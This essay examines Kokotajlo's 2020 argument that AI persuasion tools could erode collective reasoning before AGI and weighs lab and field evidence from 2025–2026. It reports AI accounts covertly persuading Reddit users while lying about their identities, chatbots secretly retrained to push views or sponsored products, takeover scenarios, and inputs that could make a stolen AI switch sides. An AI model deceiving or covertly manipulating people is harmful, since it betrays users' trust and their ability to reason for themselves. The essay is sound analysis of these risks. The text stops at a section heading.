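# Daniel Kokotajlo's "Persuasion Tools" and the claim that AI could degrade collective reasoning before AGI

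## What Kokotajlo argued in 2020

A persuasion tool is a technology that makes it easier to change what particular people believe, value or do. Recommendation feeds, chatbots and ad-targeting software can all be persuasion tools. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that such tools could outpace the defences against them well before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. He expected a decline in collective epistemology, which is how well a group finds out what is true and notices and solves its problems. Because the dangers of AI are among those problems, he expected the decline to make them harder to handle.

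In 2020, Kokotajlo, a former philosophy PhD student, was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how advanced AI could lead to very bad outcomes. According to his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), he later worked on forecasting at OpenAI, resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit.

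Kokotajlo posted the essay on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, on 20 November 2020. He labeled it "epistemic status: speculation", following the forum's convention of telling readers how much to rely on a post. The Center on Long-Term Risk has the same essay on its own site as *Persuasion Tools*, with a slightly different subtitle.

Three quotations open it. Two come from Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography and, according to Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, for long-standing contributions to AI safety. Dai pictures a system into which a user can enter any conclusion, moral ones included, together with an audience, and get back the most convincing arguments for that conclusion and that audience. Once such systems exist, anyone who joins a discussion puts their own values at risk. Benquo, another LessWrong user, asks whether most people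 already live in that world. For them, taking an argument at face value would be "not a capacity-enhancing tool, but a security vulnerability". They would do better to wave clever arguments away and look for hard-to-fake signs that the speaker is on their side. The last quotation, from Dai's list of nonstandard AI disasters, is the lurid one: "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane". (A meme is an idea or practice that spreads by copying from person to person.)

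Benquo's question is probably the more useful of the two worries, because it describes a harm that can occur even if no one is persuaded. People who protect themselves by ignoring arguments also miss the good ones, including any sound warning about AI. Kokotajlo thought people had lived in something like this world for millennia, and that better persuasion tools would push it further in that direction.

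### Six kinds of tool

Kokotajlo explains the idea through six examples, two of which, analyzers and feeders, were already in everyday use in 2020. Analyzers help a persuader craft and target a message. Political campaigns and advertisers already ran focus groups, mined demographic data and did A/B tests, which show different people different versions to find the one that works better. He asks readers to imagine this kind of analysis improving and guiding many more kinds of content. Feeders decide what people see. Most people already got their news from feeds controlled by recommendation algorithms, and he counts Google Search as a feeder too, since it shapes what people find when they look for themselves. He was fairly sure that selective reporting did more damage than fake news, which means that a feeder could mislead people badly without showing them anything false.

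One LessWrong reader extended the search example, saying that someone who researches a question through a slanted search engine ends up both misled and more confident, because they did the research themselves. Another reader thought Facebook's algorithm was already a powerful tool for persuading people to stay on Facebook.

A chatbot talks to the target directly. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, led Kokotajlo to think that chatbots "might become actually good". He cited Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot, and imagined chatbots that millions of people use daily and that their makers continually tune for engagement. An owner could then retrain such a chatbot to convince people that certain conspiracy theories are false, that certain governments are good or that certain ideologies are true. A coach instead suggests what a human persuader should say next, based on the conversation so far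 and everything known about the target. Kokotajlo had no working example of a coach in 2020, but in May 2021 he added one to the LessWrong version, a *New York Times* tool for persuading people to get vaccinated, and called it a worrying precedent.

The remaining two tools, drugs and the "Imperius curse", are stranger. Kokotajlo had heard rumours that drugs such as scopolamine make people suggestible. He put little weight on the rumours, but pointed out that alcohol already seems to lower inhibitions and that chemists might find something better. A mild drug in a dinner guest's drink could make the guest more receptive to a request that a coach had helped to word. The "Imperius curse", named after a mind-control spell in the Harry Potter books, is an input that makes its target agree to a request, adopt a belief or even switch sides in a conflict. He presumed that it would fail on humans,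 but it might work on AIs because an attacker can steal a copy of an AI and try inputs on it until one succeeds.

It is not always clear what counts as a persuasion tool. Kokotajlo later appended a very short story by Jack Clark, who went on to co-found Anthropic. In the story, a general in London in 2030 learns that memes are spreading against an official "Rule 470". He orders his staff to start a quarrel with at least three sides and no winner. Machines write the fake messages, and within hours the public is arguing instead about how rules get made. At dinner his daughter says she no longer knows whether she trusts the laws. Nobody in the story has argued for Rule 470, so it is doubtful that the general's machines count as persuasion tools. Kokotajlo conceded that the term may not cover tactics for sowing division, but he expected those tactics to grow stronger alongside persuasion tools.

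The essay was not mainly a prediction about chatbots, although a reader today could easily take it for one. About a year after it appeared, a LessWrong reviewer noted that it made no concrete predictions and wrote some that seemed to follow from it: more than 100 million people in the US and EU would talk to chatbots at least weekly, some government would turn out to have spent over $1 billion on automating propaganda, online ideological conflicts would spill into the real world more often, and the internet would split into walled gardens. Kokotajlo replied that he had not meant anything so soon. He found the predictions reasonable over about five years, meaning by 2025 or 2026, but he doubted the one about government spending and was unsure whether chatbots would "ever become a big deal". He thought the best persuasion tools of the day were of other kinds, and perhaps always would be.

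### The point of no return

The essay builds on an argument Kokotajlo made a month earlier, on 21 October 2020, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He argued that people who work on AI risk watch for the wrong date. In the ordinary sense, an AI takeover happens when AIs are firmly in political control, order humans about and hold a monopoly on violence. Someone choosing a career needs an earlier date, which Kokotajlo calls the point of no return, after which people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it much. A plan that takes effect after that point is worth little, even if AIs don't take power until years later.

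Kokotajlo gives three examples of how the point of no return could arrive early. In the first, a company has a superhuman AGI that it has not yet released. Nobody knows how to align it, meaning to make it reliably pursue what its makers intend, and rivals are so close to building their own that there is no time to talk them out of it. In the second, weak and narrow AIs have spread through the economy and earn so much money that slowing down has become politically impossible. In the third, AI is still not very capable except at persuasion, but politics has grown so tribal that AI projects and governments will not take AI risk seriously. They listen instead to factions with more money and data, and therefore better persuasion tools. Alternatively, the community of people worried about AI has fallen apart or become worse at finding the truth.

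He credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the same idea about existential risk in general, meaning the risk of a permanent catastrophe for humanity. On this view, what matters is when people can still act, and the disaster may come later. He also allows that people might lose their influence over the future gradually, over several years, and that this may have already begun. A critic on LessWrong objected that he treats this possibility as an afterthought, arguing that the loss is really gradual and any single "point" only approximates it.

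The critic's picture seems to fit persuasion tools better. A society that reasons slightly worse each year loses a little of its chance every year, rather than all of it at once. Kokotajlo may have thought so too, since the passage he carries over into *Persuasion Tools* from the earlier post is about gradual loss. "Bringing the point of no return closer" is best read as shorthand for this.

### The argument in five premises

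Kokotajlo does not number his steps, but his case runs through five premises.

1. **Strong persuasion does not need AGI.** Persuasion, he writes, "is not an AGI-complete problem": a machine could become very good at it while remaining poor at most other intellectual work. Weak forms of most of the tools already existed, and he saw no reason why they could not improve gradually.
2. **AI and data will improve the tools faster than defences improve.** This is a claim about a balance. He grants that both sides had been getting better and that nobody could say which had gained on the other. He expects the balance to tip mainly because the tools draw on AI and large datasets, two things that were advancing quickly.
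3. **Followers of ideologies will use the tools on members and outsiders.** He uses "ideology" broadly, for any cluster of memes that holds its followers and recruits new ones. Believers would use the tools on each other to fortify the faith and on everyone else to spread it.
4. **This will worsen collective epistemology.** Stronger ideologies, on his account, bring more strife, more refusal to compromise and more suppression of science.
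5. **Worse collective epistemology makes AI risk harder to handle and brings the point of no return closer.** A society that has become worse at noticing and solving problems in general has become worse at noticing and solving this one.

The last premise makes persuasion tools an existential risk factor, meaning they make a permanent catastrophe more likely even if they don't cause one themselves. Kokotajlo thought bad collective reasoning could also contribute to a third world war, revolutions, sectarian conflict or terrorism. He thought it would be "almost as bad" if reasoning declined only in the AI safety community, or only among the people that community hopes to influence. This matters for testing the argument, because surveys of a whole country could show no change even if a few institutions that decide about AI had become much harder to reason with.

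Researchers can test more or less directly whether a machine can persuade people without being generally intelligent. It is much harder to check whether persuading individuals would make a society reason worse. Persuasion tools could be powerful and still do little harm to collective epistemology if they worked better for true conclusions than for false ones, or if rival campaigns mostly cancelled out. So even good evidence for the first two premises does not establish the fourth.

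Kokotajlo concluded only that someone should investigate more thoroughly than he had how likely the decline is and when it would come. He doubted that anyone could do much to prevent it, but thought that people planning for advanced AI would plan differently if they knew that collective reasoning would be poor when it arrived. His conclusion doesn't require the premises to be probable, only plausible enough to justify the effort of investigating, so showing that one of them is shaky does not by itself show that the investigation would be a waste.

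### What he did not claim

Near the start, Kokotajlo said he did not expect the universal insanity described in the quotation. He expected slow, gradual progress in the tools, some improvement in defences, and a deterioration in collective epistemology, "but not a massive one". Towards the end, he repeated that he doubted there would be a sudden jump or a massive improvement in the tools.

Kokotajlo did not rule out more extreme outcomes, especially in a slow takeoff, where AI transforms the world over years rather than in one abrupt leap and people live for a long time with powerful but limited systems. He also makes a stronger claim in the middle of the essay than in its introduction and conclusion. There he writes that the balance "may shift heavily" towards the tools before other kinds of transformative AI arrive, whereas in the introduction he describes a shift that "isn't huge". The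 two statements are compatible if the first describes a possibility and the second his best guess. People can cite the essay for either a dramatic or a mild forecast, but the mild one is what he says he believes.

### The dispute over "AI takeover"

The essay's subtitle on LessWrong is "AI takeover without AGI or agency?", while the copy at the Center on Long-Term Risk has "AI takeover without takeoff or agency?" A LessWrong reader who liked the essay and often referred to it asked why the subtitle used the words "AI takeover", since the effects the essay describes are not what people normally mean by the phrase. The reader suggested describing persuasion tools instead as an existential risk factor, or as a way for some humans to concentrate power over others. The reader could imagine a takeover by a narrow AI that had goals, but not by a system without goals, which would have no reason to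 take over anything.

Kokotajlo conceded that the phrase "was a mistake in retrospect" and said he could not remember why he had chosen it. He guessed that he might have been alluding to his earlier post, where a takeover is only the most prominent way of reaching the point of no return. He also guessed that he might have been thinking of an ideology whose followers cement it with AI tools and then conquer the world, which could be called a takeover by AIs that are neither agents nor generally intelligent.

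He then defended that second reading separately, with two stories. In the first, an AGI with its own goals persuades humans to conquer the world in order to make as many paperclips as possible. The soldiers, managers and scientists are all human, and it would look like one group of humans defeating the rest, yet most people would call it an AI takeover. In the second story there is no AGI, only a persuasion tool. Some people set it to promote paperclips as a joke, try it on themselves, and are persuaded. They keep using and improving it so that their devotion never fades, and their growing faction conquers the world. Humans now do the planning as well as the fighting, but the world still ends up serving a goal that a machine persuaded people to adopt. Kokotajlo says this is a takeover too.

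He called the second story "super unrealistic" but believed a milder one, in which many people would use persuasion tools on themselves to become more faithful and radical believers in their existing views. Whatever worldview they fed in, which he called the payload, would contain mistakes, since everyone is wrong about something. The tool would then build a growing faction dogmatically committed to the payload, including its mistakes. He thought effects of a few percentage points would be enough to matter.

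That last step takes away most of the defence's force. In the paperclip story the tool instils a goal that nobody held before, whereas in the realistic story people choose a creed they already hold, and the tool keeps them from easily changing their minds. This is a real harm, and arguably the most interesting one in the exchange, because the group loses its means of finding its own errors. But people do it to themselves with a machine's help, so the reader's phrase, "existential risk factor", describes it better. Kokotajlo granted that this was at most a "non-central case" of AI takeover, and said that he did not care about the terminology and just found it amusing. None of the five premises depends on the label.

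## Has AI become a powerful persuader before AGI?

Kokotajlo's first two premises are that strong persuasion does not need AGI, and that AI and data will improve persuasion tools faster than defences improve. In 2020 there was little direct evidence on either. Kokotajlo gave ten reasons for the second, drawing on history, how much persuasion could still improve, and how quickly a machine can learn what works.

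The two historical reasons are the weakest, because they show that a large shift is possible but give little evidence about its direction. The balance between weapons and armour has swung several times over the centuries, and Kokotajlo thought persuaders had arguably gained ground with the printing press, then radio, then the internet. A further shift towards persuaders would fit his impression that collective reasoning had got worse during the 2010s, but the next shift could instead favour the defence.

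Seven of the ten reasons concern how much persuasion tools could improve. Many persuasion strategies work only after someone has refined them for a particular kind of target. No human has the data or the time to do this, but an AI with records of millions of conversations might. Kokotajlo imagined software that had learned to fluster people of a certain demographic with questions about machine consciousness, sympathise, change the subject, and return a week later with an argument for machine rights. Half of them would then accept the argument, compared with 10% otherwise. Language models were improving especially fast. They made it easier to measure someone's ideology, and so to train a system to change it, and they seemed likely to make chatbots and coaches usable. Premise 1 was another of the ten reasons. Kokotajlo also thought small gains would matter, and that a coach that made requests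 30% more likely to succeed would be "a big deal". He suspected there was an "overhang" of methods that nobody had developed because they were costly, risky or unethical, but that many people would copy once somebody did.

The remaining reason is feedback. Defences against propaganda improve partly because people grow wary of it. Propagandists used to learn slowly, from noisy signs, whether a message had worked. A persuasion tool can learn constantly from everyone it talks to, so it might adapt faster than the public does.

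### In the laboratory

Researchers have since tested several of these reasons almost directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a typed conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Models simply told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a control group. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, 27% more.

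These results count against Kokotajlo's picture of tricks for particular targets. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added 0.4 points of persuasion on average and never more than one. Instructions based on psychological theories of persuasion, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Making more factual claims seemed to work, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. But the personal data consisted only of a participant's initial opinion, the reasons given for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. A company can learn much more from years of chat logs, and a single conversation cannot test a trick that takes a week to work.

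His point about feedback holds up better. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict, at each turn, how much a reply would change the listener's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of open-source models by 2.3 points. A small Llama model, small enough to run on a laptop, went from about 6 points to about 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The leading companies' own models gained only 0.6 points. So a machine can learn to persuade from a record of successes and failures, and with few enough resources to make the overhang worry reasonable, but these results show no sign of runaway improvement.

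Model size affected persuasiveness less than Kokotajlo's emphasis on rapid AI progress might suggest. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times the computing power would make it 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size but had different post-training (training after the initial training on large amounts of text) differed by 3.5 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI was not consistently more persuasive when arguing for true conclusions than for false ones.

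A 10-point shift is easier to judge alongside the effect of ordinary persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with a campaign-style video in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, some participants watched an advocate argue for 30 to 60 seconds that illegal immigrants should be allowed to pay in-state college tuition, while others discussed the policy with a chatbot that argued for it. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3. These effects look larger than Hackenburg's partly because they measure the share of people who support the policy at all, so a small shift from neutral to support counts in full. The chatbots also took more of people's time, writing a median of 614 words, perhaps four times what a speaker can say in a minute.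 The results therefore suggest that a conversation persuades those who take part in it more than an ad would, but they don't show which persuades more per minute.

Chen and colleagues also found that telling GPT-4.1 to supply information, the instruction that worked best in Hackenburg's study, made it less persuasive. Its effect fell from 17.1 points to 12.7 across the two issues they tested. The same instruction slightly helped some other models, so how well it works seems to depend on the model.

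Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. After 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place, it still outperformed them by 4.1 points.

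When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it lost its lead and only matched the coached debaters. Without those limits, its replies averaged 294 words and began to appear in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The tie is evidence against the idea that the AI finds uncannily good arguments. Its advantage is still real, since chatbots outside the study don't have to type slowly, but it probably depends on people being willing to read 300-word replies.

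It also extends to behaviour, at least when little is at stake. In a further experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The AI raised giving by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that giving away pennies may not tell us much about real donations, which seems right. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tests commitment better. In its first study, a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. Yet across the versions of the conversation, effects on attitudes did not correlate with effects on actions, so the attitude figures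 can't be used to predict what people will do.

Most of the change in people's views fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants in the debating and canvassing experiments after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Views about candidates also seem harder to change than views about policies. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a summary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes an experiment in which six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the effect of a typical political ad, but less than half of what chatbots achieve on policy questions.

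All this strongly supports premise 1. The small Llama model was far from general intelligence, and its effect of about 9 points was close to the 8.3 points the elite debaters achieved, though on different issues. If "strong persuasion" means changing the mind of someone who has agreed to a typed conversation, machines could do it well before AGI.

### Outside the laboratory

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a scenario very close to one that worried Kokotajlo, in which the owner of a popular chatbot retrains it to push a view. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single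 conversation openly devoted to changing their view. The stealth chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into the kind of conversation that works. The effect may have been small partly because people presumably don't bring up any one economic policy with a chatbot very often. A more determined owner could have the chatbot raise the subject itself, though users might notice. An effect of one point, if produced by a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, is also close to the effects of a few points that Kokotajlo thought would matter. But he pictured a tool that gets stronger by working on people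 over time, and eight weeks of access had less than a twentieth of the effect of one frank argument.

Covert persuasion can work much better when people come for advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 participants choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, without telling them that a fifth of the catalogue was sponsored. The chatbot's covert promotion had a large effect. Someone who asks for a book recommendation has little reason to resist it, whereas Kalla's participants already held a view on the policy. Chatbots may therefore have more influence on questions about which people have no opinion yet, and in 2020 most of the public had no opinion on the risks of AI.

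The US midterm elections of November 2026 gave campaigns a chance to try persuading voters with chatbots. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a growing number used AI to text voters, with bots that can hold thousands of conversations in a day. One user was Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who described himself as "personally pretty against AI". In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in political texting expected a revolution, while others said that campaign texts were a limited and annoying tool that AI would not improve. The only published response rate favours the second group. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign that got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted.

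A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a campaign's chatbot texts a million voters and 1.7%, or 17,000, reply. Suppose also that each reply leads to a conversation as effective as Kalla's open one, which moved 21 people in every 100. Then about 3,570 people change their position, and support across the whole million rises by

0.017 × 21 ≈ 0.36 percentage points.

This estimate combines a campaign's reply rate with a result from an unrelated study about an economic policy. It overstates the chatbot's effect, partly because some replies will be requests to stop texting. Only 10% to 20% of the people who replied to that campaign stayed engaged for an hour or more, and if those were the only people who had a full conversation, the estimate falls to between 0.04 and 0.07 points. Even a chatbot that persuaded everyone who replied could not move the group by more than 1.7 points.

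In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that getting people's attention is harder for AI than persuading them. Simon reports an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, against $100 for traditional methods. The same budget would therefore persuade between a third more voters and about twice as many, which is the size of gain that Kokotajlo called a big deal. Simon still expects bottlenecks like the cost of reaching people to hold AI back for the foreseeable future. On these numbers, the two disagree less about how strong the tools are than about how much a moderate advantage matters.

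A covert experiment on Reddit points the other way. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. By Linch's account, the AI accounts outperformed about 98% of the forum's real users before a backlash ended the study. They also lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later analysed their tactics. Linch thinks the deception makes the episode more realistic, since anyone who uses AI for illegitimate persuasion will also lie. The forum's members were not paid survey participants, but they had asked for arguments, so the AI did not have to win their attention, which is also its main advantage in laboratory studies.

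### What to make of the gap

Tadepalli goes further than Simon and finds no evidence of effective AI persuasion "in the wild". Part of the argument is based on the election result. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in 2026, about 90% of it on the Republican side. Tadepalli argues that if the ads had worked, there should have been a late swing to Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

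The inference is weaker than it looks, because polling errors also depend on who answers and who turns out to vote, and voters had plenty of other reasons to move. A four-point error could easily hide an AI effect of a few tenths of a point, and the arithmetic above gives no reason to expect a larger one. The election is also a poor test of the impressive laboratory results, because the money went to AI-generated ads and those results concern conversations, which Hackenburg and colleagues found 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. The election makes it hard to believe that AI ads won Republicans several points, but we can't use it to distinguish the small effect Kokotajlo predicted from no effect.

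Tadepalli's other main piece of evidence is OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used ChatGPT, in which none of the five operations gained a real audience. That sample is biased, because investigators are more likely to catch clumsy operations than good ones. A more important limit, which Tadepalli acknowledges, is that the argument covers only AIs that present information and opinions directly to people, not AIs that control what a platform recommends. Such AIs, or feeders, were among Kokotajlo's main examples, and a feed has no trouble getting attention because people choose to open it several times a day. Experiments on chatbots are barely relevant to that part of his case.

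Linch tries to combine the two kinds of evidence into a single estimate. Linch places current AI's persuasive ability between that of the median human and the median professional, with persuasion including everything from deception to building relationships and movements. The estimate gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact than to the experiments. One reason is that people in persuasion-heavy industries have adopted AI about as fast as other white-collar workers, while software engineers, whose work AI does well, have adopted it much faster. This seems to be better evidence than the election, because salespeople and marketers can see whether a tool makes them money.

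The evidence for premise 2 is thinner. The tools have clearly improved. Tadepalli cites a pooled analysis of studies from 2023 to 2025 in which AI was about as persuasive as people, and by 2026 it was more persuasive than experts. But no one has measured defences over the same period, and the premise is about the difference between the two. In the midterms, people were protected mainly by ignoring the message, an old defence that AI does not seem to have weakened. If people keep ignoring strangers but rely more on their own chatbots and feeds, persuasion could gain on defences without anyone getting better at arguing, though so far that is a guess.

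### Which comes first

Premise 1 also requires persuasion tools to become strong some time before AGI, since otherwise they couldn't do slow damage before it arrives. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected the same order. In a 2023 post that Tadepalli quotes, he predicted superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence. This has come true if the standard is a text conversation with a willing stranger. But no AI comes close to meeting the harder standard in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), under which a superhuman persuader would be clearly better than the best humans in several important respects, such as politics, diplomacy and founding religious movements.

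Linch still ranks persuasion among the most important capabilities to worry about, but now considers superhuman persuasion "somewhat less likely" to arrive before AI research is fully automated. The change came after METR, which evaluates AI models, assessed how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and after other similar news. Kokotajlo's argument does not depend on superhuman persuasion, only on persuasion tools improving moderately faster than the defences against them. But the damage he describes builds up gradually, so if automated research comes first and AGI soon after, persuasion tools will have had fewer years to cause it.

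## Would stronger persuasion make societies reason worse?

Kokotajlo argues that followers of ideologies will use the tools (premise 3) and that society will reason worse as a result (premise 4). He begins with a comparison with nature.

### Ideologies as competing species

Kokotajlo compares the world's memes to an ecosystem in which many memes are in balance with their rivals until the climate changes. In this analogy, persuasion tools would change the climate. He thought ideologies would benefit because the tools would make it easier to keep existing believers and win new ones.

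Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools to bring "a rapid transition to a world with fewer, more powerful ideologies". He did not expect every ideology to have equally good tools, though he allowed that the balance of power between them might not change if they did. Larger ideologies tend to have more money and data for building tools, and the tools improve with use, so a lead would tend to grow. A community's chat logs and email threads would help it keep its members loyal, but would help its enemies if they got hold of them. Whoever controlled the tools could also standardise members' beliefs, which would mean fewer schisms.

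The word "rapid" sits awkwardly beside the slow, modest change he predicts elsewhere in the essay. The two fit together better if small advantages compound. He wrote that a tool that gave someone's memes a 10% higher replication rate would be "a big deal", and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose two memes start out equally common and one of them spreads 10% better in each round of copying. After ten rounds, it is

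1.10¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times as common as its rival. If defences halve the edge to 5%, it is still 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.6 times as common. In other words, the favoured meme goes from half of the combined total to 72% without the defences and 62% with them.

This assumes the edge persists. If rivals copy the method and audiences get used to it, so that the edge halves after every round, the favoured meme ends up only about 1.2 times as common. Kokotajlo expects the edge to last because he thinks the biggest movements will keep building better tools. But Hackenburg's team trained a model small enough to run on a laptop, and it persuaded people about as well as a much larger one, which suggests a rich movement might struggle to keep its lead.

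Someone also has to want to build the tools. In a later exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic told Kokotajlo that most media companies try to hold people's attention rather than change their minds, because attention is much easier to measure and pays for itself, whereas persuasion needs a subsidy and runs into norms against it. Kokotajlo replied that censorship should also put platforms at a disadvantage against those that don't censor, yet it was common and spreading. He knew of no platform that measured its users' opinions and trained on them directly, but he didn't think it a big stretch that one might. The critic seems right about most companies, but premise 3 only requires that some movements and governments pay for persuasion, and the critic expected that some would.

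### Fewer ideologies, or stickier ones

The LessWrong reader who had questioned the phrase "AI takeover" also doubted that the number of ideologies mattered much. The number could stay about the same while each ideology became "stickier", or harder for its followers to leave. Debate would get harder, and fewer sources would have the trust of several sides. The reader compared this to the Covid pandemic, when some people refused vaccines and masks partly because they did not trust public health advice. In an extreme version, society would splinter into bubbles whose values never change again. Kokotajlo agreed and said that perhaps he had been wrong to emphasise the number.

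The concession arguably strengthens his argument. The prediction of fewer ideologies depends on some groups having better access to the tools and keeping that advantage, but the prediction of stickier ideologies does not. If every group used the same tools on its own members, no group would grow at another's expense, but all of them would become harder to reason with. *Risks from AI persuasion*, another essay on the subject, includes both outcomes in its worst case. Very effective persuasion could pass ideologies on with little change and favour those that seek to expand, leading to either stable authoritarianism or isolated groups that cooperate badly.

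Some evidence counts against stickiness. A study published by the ADL, a US organisation that fights antisemitism, recounts earlier experiments in which people who believed classic conspiracy theories, such as those about the Kennedy assassination, talked to an AI that argued against the theories. Their confidence fell sharply and stayed down, mainly because of the facts the AI presented. So the same technology can also weaken a belief, if the believer agrees to the conversation. People who wanted to keep others in an ideology would presumably try to prevent such conversations.

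### Which ideas win

Another commenter thought the problem was not specific to AI. In any technological and social setting, some values are easier to spread and to persuade people to adopt, and the commenter called these "attractive". The values that are attractive after a new invention will probably resemble those that were attractive before it, so most will already be common. The usual hope is that we can be happy with the attractive values, because wiser versions of what people already value tend to win when people think things over. A new technology, or anything else that changes how people deliberate, could upset this, and persuasion would be just one example.

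The commenter added that people's skill at persuasion matters only relative to the other skills that shape the future. If it mattered on its own, we should worry about education too, since it makes people better at arguing. On this view it is unclear whether AI makes things better or worse, though any sharp change calls for unusual caution.

Kokotajlo agreed with much of this, including that nobody would get far by trying to spread a love of paperclips, but he doubted that culture adapts fast enough. Memes evolve much faster than animals, but technology might change the environment faster still, so ideas suited to one environment would not have time to spread before the next one arrived. He also saw no reason to assume that attractive values are good ones. He worried a little less about beliefs than values, because reality can correct a false belief, but he thought many false beliefs were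 still attractive.

He responded to the question of relative skill only by saying that education had not recently made people much more rational as a group, and that the internet had probably had a larger effect. This doesn't settle the matter, because AI can improve many skills besides persuasion. A society whose members are 10% easier to mislead might still solve its problems better if AI makes it much quicker at research or at checking claims. Premise 4 is about the balance between these effects, and evidence that AI persuades well is evidence about only one of them.

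### Had collective reasoning already declined?

Kokotajlo also uses his impression that collective reasoning had got worse as a reason to doubt that the truth would win if every side of a debate had powerful software for making arguments. He offers no measurement to support it, and he grants that Google Search, Wikipedia and online forums should have helped.

The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum had nearly the opposite impression, and thought 2021 looked like "a sort of epistemic golden age". In the critic's view, there was very little conformism and censorship by historical standards, polarisation was roughly normal, and useful websites and blogs were multiplying, some with influence among powerful people. The critic thought people are quick to imagine decline. The critic also argued that how easy it is to get key parts of society to recognise and handle a tricky new problem has probably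 varied chaotically since the dawn of civilisation, and that the effect of any one technology on this would be hard to predict. Kokotajlo's reasoning, the critic added, would also have led people to predict disaster from radio, television and many other inventions.

Kokotajlo replied that the present was a golden age for people who could resist filter bubbles and propaganda, but that everyone believes they can. He said that information was more available than ever, but that most propaganda is true, and he thought people with extreme political views tend to be better informed than average. He agreed that the chart would be chaotic, and said he was not predicting anything unprecedented, since radio had partly enabled totalitarianism. But he thought the next move was predictable, because propaganda and censorship were getting cheaper and more effective and he saw nothing rising to counter them.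 He expected most of their improvement to come from sources other than AI, such as data.

Kokotajlo and his critic were partly talking about different things, since good websites help a curious person but may not help the group. Still, the critic's claims about censorship and polarisation are about groups, and Kokotajlo had no figures to counter them. He admitted in the same exchange that he lacked good metrics for any of this and said he was working on the problem. The claimed past decline is best treated as an impression that some thoughtful people share and others don't, so it should add very little confidence in premise 4.

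A commenter on the essay's Effective Altruism Forum copy was more hopeful, arguing that historically a few political interests tend to dominate a new medium at first, but then more voices join and a slow debate begins. The commenter thought this debate favours the truth because the truth is more convincing and people want to know it. Kokotajlo answered that the printing press may have helped cause Europe's religious wars, though he had no idea whether its good effects outweighed the bad ones. He thought science, business and sports betting lean towards the truth overall, while religion and politics do not seem to. When the commenter suggested that more reasonable voices would join social media, Kokotajlo replied that almost the whole world was already on it.

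In his examples, people face consequences for being wrong. A gambler or an investor loses money fairly soon, and an experiment can embarrass a scientist, but a voter with a mistaken view of foreign policy faces almost no personal consequences. Debate about AI risk falls somewhere in between. Researchers can test some claims about today's systems, but the clearest test of the most important claim, that a future system could cause a catastrophe, may come too late to help. Even if every medium does improve eventually, the improvement can take long enough for religious wars to happen first, and there may not be much time before AGI.

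### Does truth have an advantage?

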